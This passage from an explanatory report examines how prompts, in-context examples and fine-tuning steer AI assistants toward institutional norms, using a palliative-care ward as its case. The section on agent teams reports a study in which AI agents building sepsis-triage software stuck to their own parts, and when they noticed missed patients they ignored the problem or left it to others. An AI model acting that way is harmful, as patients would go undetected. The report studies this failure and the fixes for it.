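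Naming a profession has a similar drawback. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer the ten survey questions as members of 234 occupations. The answers mostly stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map but shifted within it, toward secular values for auditors and toward self-expression for counselors. The prompt "You are a palliative nurse" may therefore bring in values that nobody on the committee has approved.

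### Describing the conduct

A longer description doesn't always help, because a norm has to describe what the assistant should do. One prompt in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a man named Aarav from India, who is not very happy and thinks you need to be careful when dealing with people. That might help a model imitate a survey respondent, but an assistant would learn from it only what Indians are supposedly like, not how to treat an Indian patient.

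An experiment by Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how much the description adds. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, they tried to get a small Llama model, with 3 billion weights, to stress one of four values when it answered questions about climate change: scientific accuracy, technology and economic efficiency, social equity, or the interests of future generations. They compared their own method, internal steering, which adds a calculated adjustment to the model's activity while it writes, with asking for the emphasis in the system prompt.

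For each question, a second AI model compared the steered response with an ordinary one and judged which of them put more emphasis on a given value. The score subtracts side effects from the intended effect:

net effect = (share of wins on the requested value) − (average share of wins on the other three)

On 200 questions, the prompt scored 16.9% and internal steering scored 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). An institution that can't access a commercial model's internals would therefore have lost nothing measurable on this test by using only the prompt. An institution that runs an open model itself could combine the two methods. Together they scored 27.7% on half of the questions, with steering at half strength.

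However, the prompt's score depended heavily on its wording. Pan and colleagues tried three versions on 50 of the questions. Simply asking the model to emphasize the value scored 12.6%. Adding a description of the value raised the score to 21.5%. Assigning the model a role and describing what someone in that role cares about raised it to 29.2%. For social equity, the scores ranged from 8.0% to 42.7%. These results suggest that describing a norm works better than just naming it, at least for a small model on one subject. Assigning a role worked best, but most of the roles were advocates and specialists, whose job is to stress one thing. A hospital assistant told to act as an advocate for discretion would probably be too discreet.

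Stressing one value also shifts others. In an example from Pan and colleagues that used uncorrected internal steering, someone asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. The model was supposed to stress scientific accuracy, but it based its argument on cost savings and property value. With the three prompts, the responses won 44% to 49% of the comparisons on values nobody had requested, where 50% would mean no change. Those values weakened slightly on average, but the average could hide a larger drop in one of them.

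On the ward, an instruction to be discreet about prognosis could also make the assistant vague about side effects. The unit can measure this as Pan and colleagues did, by asking the same questions about medicines with and without the instruction and having a nurse compare the answers. It can also word the instruction so that it applies only to prognosis. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) takes this approach with simulated survey respondents by asking for descriptions that push a model toward one specific answer "while suppressing broader inferences".

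### Giving one agent responsibility

Some institutions will use a team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, instead of a single assistant. One agent might look up a patient's record, another draft a reply and a third translate it. A norm in their shared instructions can then go unfollowed because each agent leaves it to the others.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. They gave the task to a single agent and to a team with one manager and eight programmers. With the most capable model, the share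 of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With two of the weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the whole system, and when they noticed it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team's instructions and structure. Averaged over the models, making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change anyone's work raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together by 32. A group chat raised it by about 12 points, which could have been chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't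 reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible.

Teams with a lead tested the system and fixed the problems they found. The document hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work. Using both was also the most reliable approach on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where each measure alone gave uneven results. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead alone raised teams of one older model above the single agent's ethics score. All the agents were Claude models, and none of them talked to patients, so a hospital can't count on gains of this size. But the measures are easy to copy. The hospital could give every agent the norm text and have one of them check each message to a patient against it, with the authority to rewrite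 or stop the message.

### Drafting the prompt

The evidence suggests putting a short opening before the ward's five instructions:

> You are the information assistant for a palliative-care unit. You explain medicines, translate, and draft notes for patients, relatives and staff. The instructions below limit only what you tell patients and relatives about diagnosis and prognosis. Answer questions about medicines, side effects, food and visits as fully as you otherwise would.

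The opening defines the assistant's role by its tasks, so the model has less to fill in from what it associates with nurses. It names no culture or religion. The last two sentences are meant to limit spillover, and the ward should check that they do. They also conflict with the fourth instruction, because an honest answer about a medicine can reveal a prognosis. The order of priority in the fifth instruction resolves this conflict in favor of a referral, unless the patient needs the information to stay safe.

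Because wording matters so much, the unit should write two or three versions of each important instruction and test them on the same messages, including some likely to make the assistant break the rule. The tone should stay the same across versions, or the unit won't know whether content or tone made the difference. If an instruction still fails after a few clear sentences, adding more of the same kind may help little, as the leveling-off in Miehling's experiment suggests. The model's existing tendency may be too strong for that wording to override.

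Much other advice about prompts is based on custom. Engineers put rules in capital letters, repeat the most important one at the end, prefer "do" to "don't", or tell the model that lives depend on its answer. Any of these may help with a particular model, but none of the experiments described here tested them separately, so the unit should treat each as a guess to test. The same is true of the reasons beside the rules and the explicit order of priority in the ward's own text. Both are worth keeping even if they don't affect the model, because staff and patients need them to discuss and contest the rules.

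## Showing the norms through examples

The ward's fourth instruction requires the assistant to say that the senior doctor answers questions about prognosis for every patient. It doesn't show how to say this to a frightened man at night without frightening him more, but a three-sentence demonstration can. The unit can base demonstrations on its existing file of decided cases, which includes the patient who asked about renewing his passport. This approach, which researchers call in-context alignment, places examples of good responses in the model's context so that it responds in the same way.

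### Where the method comes from

The first experiments tested whether a pre-trained model needs post-training at all. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that Meta had not post-trained. Such a model may respond to a question by listing more questions. For each new request, a search program picked about nine of the most similar requests from 9,716 that ChatGPT had answered, and put them and their answers in front of the new request. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them. With examples picked at random, it won 62.9%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from including good answers of any kind, and the rest from choosing relevant ones.

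Han also found that when someone asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed insult, the model sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. The two examples most similar to the request, about a dirty joke and a curse, contained refusals, and the next three were harmless requests with ordinary answers. Han suspects that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used the same prompt of about 1,000 tokens for every request, made up of a system prompt and three examples with carefully written answers. One example request asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer comforts the person, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better, rather than flatly refusing. OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The smallest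 Llama 2 averaged 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with plain ones, 3.72 with retrieved ones and 4.33 with the three curated ones. Meta's own post-trained version scored 4.47. With two stronger pre-trained models, the prompt slightly outscored post-training.

Only the curated examples came with a system prompt, which could account for some of their lead. But *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) varied the format, the system prompt and the examples, and found that the examples mattered most. Adding more examples didn't always help. Lin and colleagues went from three examples to eight, and one of the five new ones was about safety. The small Llama's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five scores fell a little.

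To explain why three examples could do so much, Lin and colleagues compared pre-trained and post-trained models token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the post-trained model's token was also the pre-trained model's first choice, and at 92.2% it was among the first three. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style. For norms, that conclusion understates how much a single word can matter. Replies that open with "sorry" and "Of course" may differ in only one early token, but that difference can determine whether a patient gets an answer.

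*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later found that post-trained models still beat Lin's method in most cases. *ABC Align* (2024), a method for fitting models to an organization's constraints, combines examples with two kinds of further training. A hospital will normally buy a post-trained model, so it needs to know whether examples can change how such a model behaves.

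### How many examples it takes

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the examples in its prompt as evidence. It learned in pre-training that the parts of a document usually belong together, so it infers what the examples have in common and continues accordingly. For norms, let D be the demonstrations and let c be one candidate set of norms that the assistant might be following. (In the earlier formulas, c stood for the deployer's text.) Then

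P(y | x, D) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | D)

The probability of a response y to a message x is its average probability under the candidate norms, with each norm weighted by its probability given the demonstrations.

Suppose there are only two candidate norms, the model's default of answering patients directly and the ward's norm of referring questions about prognosis to the doctor. Post-training has made the default 20 times as probable as the ward's norm. Each demonstration is twice as likely under the ward's norm as under the default, so each one doubles the odds in the ward's favor. The ward's norm is still less probable after four demonstrations, at 16 to 20, but more probable after five, at 32 to 20. If the default started out 1,000 times as probable, it would take ten demonstrations, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The number of demonstrations needed therefore only doubles when the default's initial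 odds are 50 times higher.

Making the ward's norm more likely than the default isn't enough for a hospital. After five examples in the easier case, the ward's norm has a probability of 62%. If the assistant refers 95% of such questions under that norm and 5% under the default, it will refer about 60% of them. After ten examples, it will refer 93%.

Real models depart from this arithmetic in several ways. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave post-trained models up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of traits the models rarely display, such as believing that life has no meaning. The models' behavior changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off, much as the formula predicts. But each new example added less evidence than the one before, so the models needed more examples than multiplication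 implies. If evidence grew only with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, the easier case would take 19 examples instead of 5, and the harder one 100 instead of 10.

Because the curve is S-shaped, a unit that sees no change after three examples and stops may be giving up too early. Near the steep part of the curve, deleting one example may change the assistant's behavior a good deal.

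By the simple calculation above, the order of the examples shouldn't matter, but Xie and colleagues found that it did in small models they trained on artificial text. They also found that a model sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. A model also has to distinguish between far more than two candidates. Five examples of the assistant referring a patient to the doctor fit the ward's norm, but they fit "refer every question to the doctor" just as well.

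### What post-training does to learning from examples

The *Spectrum Tuning* experiment described earlier suggests that post-training makes the starting odds steeper. To explain why post-trained models did worse in it, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two uses of examples. Some examples bring out an ability the model already has, such as translating. Others have to override what the model would otherwise expect, for instance about how a particular person will answer a survey. The researchers call success at the second use "in-context steerability."

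On eight ordinary tests of ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On tasks that required steering, it lowered accuracy far more often than it raised accuracy, and two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer someone would prefer, which is close to what post-training trains models to do. On tasks with free-text answers, such as people's written opinions, post-training lowered the probability that models gave the real text in 117 of 144 comparisons and raised it in only 2.

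Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they haven't tested. Post-training may create expectations too strong for a handful of examples to override. It may include too many tasks with one right answer. Or developers may have fitted the models too closely to particular benchmarks.

Accuracy scores also don't capture all the damage from post-training. In one test, models predicted how individuals would answer World Values Survey questions from up to about twenty of their other answers. After post-training, the accuracy of Google's Gemma fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. An assistant that is already sure what a person wants has no reason to follow the ward's first instruction, which is to ask.

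The paper is named after its remedy, which starts again from the pre-trained model. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Most of the tasks have many acceptable answers or answers that vary from person to person. Each training text contains a description of the task, then a series of questions and answers from the same source in random order. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the model's prediction of the answers. The model has to spread probability across many possible answers to predict the first one well, then update those probabilities based on the earlier answers to predict the later ones. It has to make the same kind of update when a deployer gives it examples.

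On unfamiliar tasks, the new models were more accurate than the pre-trained ones in 3 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in 2 and about the same in 10. The method mostly preserves an ability that ordinary post-training weakens. On the World Values Survey test, the new models scored two to four percentage points higher than the post-trained ones. However, they did worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests and often missed exact requirements such as "in five words", so a hospital couldn't use one with patients. A hospital also can't retrain a commercial model this way, because the companies that sell the leading assistants rarely release the pre-trained versions.

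### Choosing examples by what a group cares about

Han's search program looked for requests on similar subjects. The *Spica* framework starts from the observation that the most similar example may not be the most useful. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, someone asks whether to believe in God. A search by subject returns an earlier question about the pros and cons of religion. For a group that doesn't want AI to make personal decisions for people, a question about lying to a friend may be a better example, because its approved response declines to decide. *Spica* works in four steps.

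1. Build a scenario bank. Each scenario contains a request, several possible responses and individual people's ratings of them from 1 to 5. The researchers took 360 requests on values and controversies from an existing collection of conversations. For each, they had a model refuse politely, state the facts briefly, give them in detail, set out several perspectives, and recommend something.
2. Score each scenario for each group. Stability is high when members give the same response similar ratings. Contrast is high when each member rates some responses much better than others.
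3. When a new request arrives, retrieve the scenarios with the lowest predicted mismatch between the group's ratings of the old responses and its likely ratings of the new ones.
4. Put the retrieved scenarios into the prompt, with labels such as "appropriate" and "inappropriate".

Contrast uses the variance in a person's ratings to show how much they care which response is given. A nurse who rates five responses 1, 1, 5, 1 and 2 has a variance of 2.4 and wants the third. A nurse who rates them 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 has a variance of 0.16 and would accept any of them. If most of the ward's nurses are like the second nurse, the scenario is a poor demonstration even though they all agree.

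The predicted mismatch combines the scores:

mismatch(x, x′) = w₁ · similarity(x, x′) + w₂ · stability(x′) + w₃ · contrast(x′) + constant

Here x is the new request and x′ is a stored one. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each group, using another 150 requests. Most weights were negative, since a similar, stable and high-contrast scenario should produce less mismatch.

Chen and colleagues tested the framework on four groups of Americans: Democrats and Republicans who did or didn't regularly take part in religious activities. They first compared ways of presenting the retrieved scenarios to GPT-4o. The prompt included either the best-rated response alone or both the best-rated and worst-rated ones, given in full or as a one-line description such as "politely refuse to provide further assistance". The figures are changes in people's ratings on the five-point scale compared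 with GPT-4o without examples.

| What the prompt contained | Best response only | Best and worst responses |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the approach | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Full text of the response | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Full responses helped only when the prompt also showed what not to do. A good answer alone has many features and doesn't show which of them led to its rating. Comparing it with a bad answer to the same request makes the difference clear. None of the four versions reliably helped a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

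In the final test, new participants rated responses to 75 new requests. The researchers compared ordinary in-context alignment, which retrieves examples by similarity and shows only the best response, with a version of *Spica* that shows the best and worst responses in full.

| Group | Ordinary in-context alignment | *Spica* |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
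| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Ordinary retrieval made the assistant slightly worse for Republicans, even though the examples came from their own ratings. *Spica* removed that gap but made the assistant slightly worse for Democrats. An institution that checks only the average could miss this kind of harm, because the averages across all four groups differ by about 0.05 points.

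All these effects are small, and the difference across all groups was not statistically significant. The improvement for non-religious Republicans was only just significant (p = 0.044), and it was one of several comparisons with at most about 20 raters per group. It is also unclear whether the new way of retrieving examples produced the gain, because *Spica* also included the bad responses, and adding those to the prompt had produced a gain of 0.14 points by itself in the earlier comparison. Each response in the bank was guaranteed only two ratings per group, which is too few to distinguish a shared norm from two people who happened to agree.

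When the researchers merged the four groups into one, *Spica*'s extra scores no longer helped. A mixed population has fewer shared norms for the scores to capture. The scores would probably help a hospital more with a professional norm that its nurses share than with the wishes of patients who have only their location in common.

### Sixty communities on Reddit

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Spica*, is a broader test based on Reddit, a website whose discussion groups have their own opinions and manners. It covers 19 fields with 30 pairs of contrasting communities, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children. For each topic that both communities in a pair discussed, GPT-4o read 50 comments from each and wrote three open questions and two multiple-choice questions, with each community's answers. Four rounds with different comments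 gave 12 demonstrations per community and topic. The full set has 8,328 demonstrations and 5,552 multiple-choice items.

Thirteen models then tried to pick each community's answer from four options. They did so in five set-ups:

- The question alone.
- Twelve of the community's examples on other topics.
- The community's name.
- Twelve of its examples on the same topic.
- Twelve examples on the same topic and the name.

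The best models scored about 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. Nearly all of them did better with examples on the same topic than with no examples or examples on other topics. Adding the community's name helped further, especially for Qwen and Llama models. (The appendix labels its sample prompts the other way round, with the name in the prompt for examples alone. This is probably a mistake, but if the labels are right, the name's contribution is uncertain.) The two Claude models did best with the name alone, perhaps because they had learned about these communities in training. No model has learned about one particular palliative-care unit in training, so a hospital has more reason than a famous forum to supply examples. It needs examples for each subject, since those about prognosis may not help the model much with questions about visitors.

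Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Communities with clear doctrines, such as dietary or religious groups, were easier to imitate than those united by a taste in music. On abortion, the models' scores ranged from 28% to 81%.

The team also fine-tuned five of the smaller models on each community's demonstrations, plus some extra demonstrations. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of these models.

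| Model | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.607 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.340 | 0.377 |

Only the smallest Llama did better after fine-tuning, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either method. Each community had 200 to 500 demonstrations, which the researchers think is too few for fine-tuning. The result is relevant to a ward, which would struggle to write even 200, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning would work with several thousand. The choice between the methods also depends on more than accuracy.

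The test also favors prompting over fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and the test questions together, from the same comments, so three of the twelve examples in the prompt came from the same batch as the question. The prompt could sometimes contain the answer almost word for word. A fine-tuned model was trained on the same examples, but among hundreds of others, and did not have them in its prompt. When a patient asks something new, no example will match the question as closely.

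The abstract compares the models' 65% with an accuracy of 81% for human experts, but the body of the paper reports no such accuracy. It reports an agreement of 0.815, corrected for chance, between four volunteers' combined answers and GPT-4o's. The volunteers chose between two options, whereas the models chose among four. The gap between models and people could therefore be larger or smaller than the abstract implies. GPT-4o's reading of 50 comments also defines the right answer throughout, so a model can lose marks for interpreting a community more accurately than GPT-4o did.

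The models mainly had to identify opinions. An assistant that can tell which answer a community would give may still not behave as that community wants when someone asks it for help.

### Examples for judging drafts

Examples can also teach a model to grade responses instead of writing them. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called few-shot comparative regression. A model reads a request with all its possible responses and scores each response on one attribute at a time, such as care or fairness. Its prompt contains five similar requests with the right scores, chosen so that every level of the scale appears at least once. A simple formula then selects the response whose scores are closest to the profile the deployer wants.

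The method beat describing the profile in a system prompt on two sets of questions, one about morals and one about qualities such as correctness and length. With the method, a Llama model with 70 billion weights picked the right response 58.9% of the time on the moral questions, against 54.8% with the description. On the other set, it scored 68.4% against 57.2%. Picking at random would get about half right. When Adams and colleagues instead added five examples of correct choices to the description, accuracy either hardly changed or fell by up to 2.6 percentage points. The model seems to have learned less from being told which response won than from being shown what high, middling and low scores look like.

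The ward could have the assistant draft three replies and have a second model score each for honesty, gentleness and how much it reveals about the prognosis. This takes longer because each attribute needs its own prompt. The formula would also need changing because it measures overall distance, so being very gentle could make up for a reply's slight dishonesty. Since the ward puts honesty first, it should discard any dishonest draft before comparing the rest.

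### Choosing the ward's examples

The Bayesian formula suggests choosing demonstrations for a prompt by how much more likely they are under the unit's norm than under rival norms. The passport case counts against the habit of answering directly, but not against "refer everything to the doctor". To count against that rule, the unit needs an example in which the assistant fully answers a question that might seem to call for a referral. If an assistant following the unit's norm would answer that way 90% of the time, and one that refers everything would do so 1% of the time, this example shifts the odds against referring everything by 90 to 1. Six more examples like the passport case, at 2 to 1 each, would shift the odds against the direct-answer habit by 64 to 1 but would not change the odds against referring everything.

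The following set has examples on both sides of the line. The rejected responses are mistakes that a well-meaning assistant could easily make.

| Request | Response the unit wants | Response it rejects | Rival norm it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks whether to renew his passport for next summer | Says that the senior doctor answers questions like this for every patient, and offers to tell her that he asked | Encourages him to plan a trip | Answer anything that isn't about illness |
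| A patient asks how much of his morphine would be dangerous | Gives the information in full, and explains how to reach a nurse at once | Refers him to the doctor | Refer every question about medicines |
| A patient says that he knows his prognosis and wants to go over it again | Refers him kindly to the doctor, as it would anyone else | Discusses the prognosis because he says he knows it | Trust whatever the patient reports |
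| A daughter wants gentle words to explain why her father sleeps so much | Says in plain words that his medicines can make him drowsy, if that is the reason | Writes that he is resting to get his strength back | Comfort matters more than accuracy |
| A nurse asks for a handover summary | Includes the full diagnosis | Leaves the diagnosis out | Never mention a diagnosis |

The unit should write the responses out in full in the prompt and label each one clearly, since *Spica*'s counterexamples helped only when given as full text. The evidence for including rejected responses comes mainly from one model that providers have since replaced, and a model could conceivably copy a mistake it has just read. The unit should therefore compare the assistant's replies with and without the rejected responses in the prompt.

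The incidental details should vary. If every patient who gets a referral is an old man and everyone who gets a full answer is a nurse, the examples fit a norm about who is asking just as well as the norm the unit wants. A short explanation after each example further narrows the range of norms that fit, as the recorded reason does in the file of decided cases. Explanations might also have helped with Han's mixed results, where the examples included no reasons for the refusals.

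Each example also has to agree with the written instructions. The committee should read examples as closely as rules, because a kind but slightly misleading sample answer would teach the assistant that the ban on falsehood has exceptions. Before using real cases, the committee should remove names and other identifying details, since anyone who gets the assistant to repeat its prompt could read them.

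A fixed set of five to ten examples is easiest to approve and gives every patient an assistant with the same instructions. Once the file of cases outgrows a fixed set, the unit can retrieve a few for each request, but it must then approve the collection and the search method without seeing every combination of examples that will be used. Alternatively, it can keep the most important examples in every prompt and retrieve only the rest. Han placed the most relevant examples last, next to the request. That is a reasonable order to start with, but the unit should try several because order can affect the result. It should also keep some decided cases out of both the prompt and the collection, so that it can later test the assistant on cases it hasn't been shown.

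## Choosing between prompts, examples and fine-tuning

Suppose the ward has given the assistant its five instructions and examples, and the assistant still tells some patients too much. The ward could revise the prompt or look for a way to fine-tune the model. In experiments, fine-tuning sometimes does better than a prompt and sometimes worse, although it sounds more thorough because it changes the model's weights. The two also differ in ways that are clear without testing.

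| | Instructions | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A page of text | Five to a few dozen approved cases | Hundreds to thousands of approved cases |
| Cost | Staff time, and a little for each message | The same, with more text per message | Collecting cases, training and testing, then all of it again for each new base model |
| Time to revise, once approved | Minutes | Minutes | Days or weeks |
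| What outsiders can read | The rules | The cases, from which they have to infer the rules | The training data, if the institution publishes it, but not its effect on the model |
| Who must hold the weights | The provider | The provider | The institution, or a provider that sells fine-tuning |

Many institutions can decide from the last row alone. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and a developer complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, that the service offered only versions of GPT-4.1 and one reasoning model, o4-mini. An institution that wants to train a model may therefore have to use a weaker one than it could prompt.

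### The same examples in a prompt or in training

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, using the same examples for both. The researchers used pre-trained versions of Mistral, with 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 3 to 4,000 examples and put as many in the prompt as would fit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

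On a user's first message, prompt examples and fine-tuning worked about equally well for Mistral up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama did better when they were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up. On a follow-up question, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, and both did worse with examples in the prompt than with none.

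The examples all stopped after one reply, which probably explains the poor follow-ups. In a separate test, adding three examples with a second question and answer raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.43. The ward's examples should therefore include a patient who asks again after being referred. But the experiment measured how well models without post-training follow instructions in general, so it is weak evidence about overriding an assistant's habits. On community opinions, prompting also did better than fine-tuning for most of the small models fine-tuned in the STEER-BENCH comparison.

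Prompting and fine-tuning can also differ in how well a model handles new cases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning or by putting them in the prompt. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but weren't among them. When the model was fine-tuned on sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described him, it almost never picked the right name when given the description. It nearly always did when the same sentences were in its prompt. Fine-tuning did about as well once the researchers had a model work out such inferences beforehand and added them to the training data.

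Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result using strings of symbols from artificial languages, which no model could have seen. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, giving both methods up to 1,024 strings and using the best settings they found for each. Fine-tuned models were better at distinguishing new valid strings in the same language from faulty ones. When the test used a different language, the methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new language was close to the original.

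Ghosh's team thinks earlier comparisons disagree partly because they gave the methods unequal numbers of examples, used models of different sizes, or stopped training too early. Results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. Training on passport questions might teach the assistant to handle passports very well and blood tests badly, unless someone writes out the variations. This is an inference from experiments on facts and grammar, neither of which involved a norm.

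### Learning to answer from a perspective

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) used two tasks closer to norms. In the first, a model decided whether a value, such as the right to life, supported an act, such as stealing food to feed orphans, opposed it or did neither. In the second, it predicted the most common answer to an American survey question within a given group, such as liberals.

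The researchers prompted Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) to reason step by step before answering. They also fine-tuned the models, separately, on right answers alone and on answers with explanations. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

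| Method | Moral situations, Llama | Moral situations, Qwen | Survey questions, Llama | Survey questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on AI-written explanations | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning did best throughout. With Llama, it needed only 10% to 20% of the examples about moral situations, or 25% to 30% of the survey questions, to match the other kinds of training. Together, the experiments took an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 chips, which are used to train AI.

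The comparison gave training an advantage, however. The prompts contained no examples, while the training drew on collections of 218,000 and 91,000 labeled items, which also supplied the test items. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan note that their method doesn't help without the right kind of labeled data, which no hospital has in such quantities.

A stronger model also closed much of the gap without any training. GPT-4.1, prompted to reason, scored 76.5% on the moral situations and 66.3% on the survey questions. When the researchers gave "supports", "opposes" and "neither" equal weight, it scored slightly higher on the moral situations than the better of the two small models (72.3% against 71.9%). With the same adjustment, it scored far lower on the survey questions (49.0% against about 74%).

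Reinforcement learning didn't make the models easier to check. Another AI model read each model's reasoning, without knowing which value or group was involved, and tried to work out the final answer. It succeeded about 96% of the time with GPT-4.1, but with the trained Llama only 77% on moral situations and 70% on survey questions. The trained model tended to consider several points of view before choosing one. That may be good thinking, but a committee couldn't rely on the written reasoning to learn which norm the model had followed.

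### Single answers and how they go together

A model can come close to people's answers on every question and still misrepresent how their values are related. Suppose three groups score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the importance of religion, and the same on the importance of obedience, so the most religious group also values obedience most. A model that gives the right scores for religion but 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for obedience is never off by more than 0.2, yet it reverses the relationship between religion and obedience.

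Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured both kinds of error in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. They compared prompts that assigned the model a persona with OpinionGPT, a set of adapters for the same model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Each adapter was trained on the posts of one group on Reddit, such as Germans or people over 30. The researchers had the model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each, on behalf of ten groups.

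On single questions, the adapters came closer to the real answers than the prompts did for eight of the ten groups. The prompts made each group's answers too uniform, often reducing them to one stereotyped answer, while the adapters often made them more divided than they really are.

Williams's team calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the groups, for the models and for real people. They then correlated the two sets of results, so that 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no resemblance. The prompts scored 0.158 and the adapters, which did better on single answers, scored 0.090. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the prompts scored 0.240 and the adapters −0.018. Two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 against each other.

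An institution's norms also depend on each other. The ward's refusal to discuss prognosis is acceptable only because the assistant tells the doctor that the patient asked. An assistant that has learned the refusal well but often fails to tell the doctor might score well on a list of separate questions and still leave the father with nobody to talk to.

Fine-tuning can also erase differences between people. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion weights on survey answers from 14 countries. The models then matched real individuals' answers better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but their answers for people from different countries became much more alike. On a scale where 0 means that everyone gets the same answer, real people scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training, and all of them scored below 11 afterwards. They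 had improved their match with individuals by favoring the most common answers. For example, when asked how often people attend religious services, the tuned models leaned heavily toward the most common of the seven answers, which only 39% of people had given.

### Survey answers and conduct

Much cultural fine-tuning starts from surveys because they are free and cover many countries. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and treated each culture's typical answer as correct. They had GPT-4 rephrase the questions to produce more training data, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at about $6 each. They tested the models mainly on classifying posts, for example as offensive or inoffensive. The tuned models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average. More data helped up to a point, but performance fell when the number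 of generated examples rose from 500 to 1,000.

The original GPT-3.5 had only a one-line prompt saying, for instance, that it was an Arabic chatbot that knew Arabic very well, so the experiment shows that training can beat a poor prompt. It is also odd that opinions about family and politics would help a model recognize an insult.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the approach on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and found a simpler explanation for the gains. Survey training raised the pre-trained version's average score on offensive posts from 23.77 to 27.21, but it also cut the share of unusable replies from 20% to 15%, because the model had become better at answering in the required form. The score of the post-trained version, which an institution would normally use, fell from 30.00 to 27.98. Training on a culture's answers also did not reliably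 make a model the best at that culture's posts.

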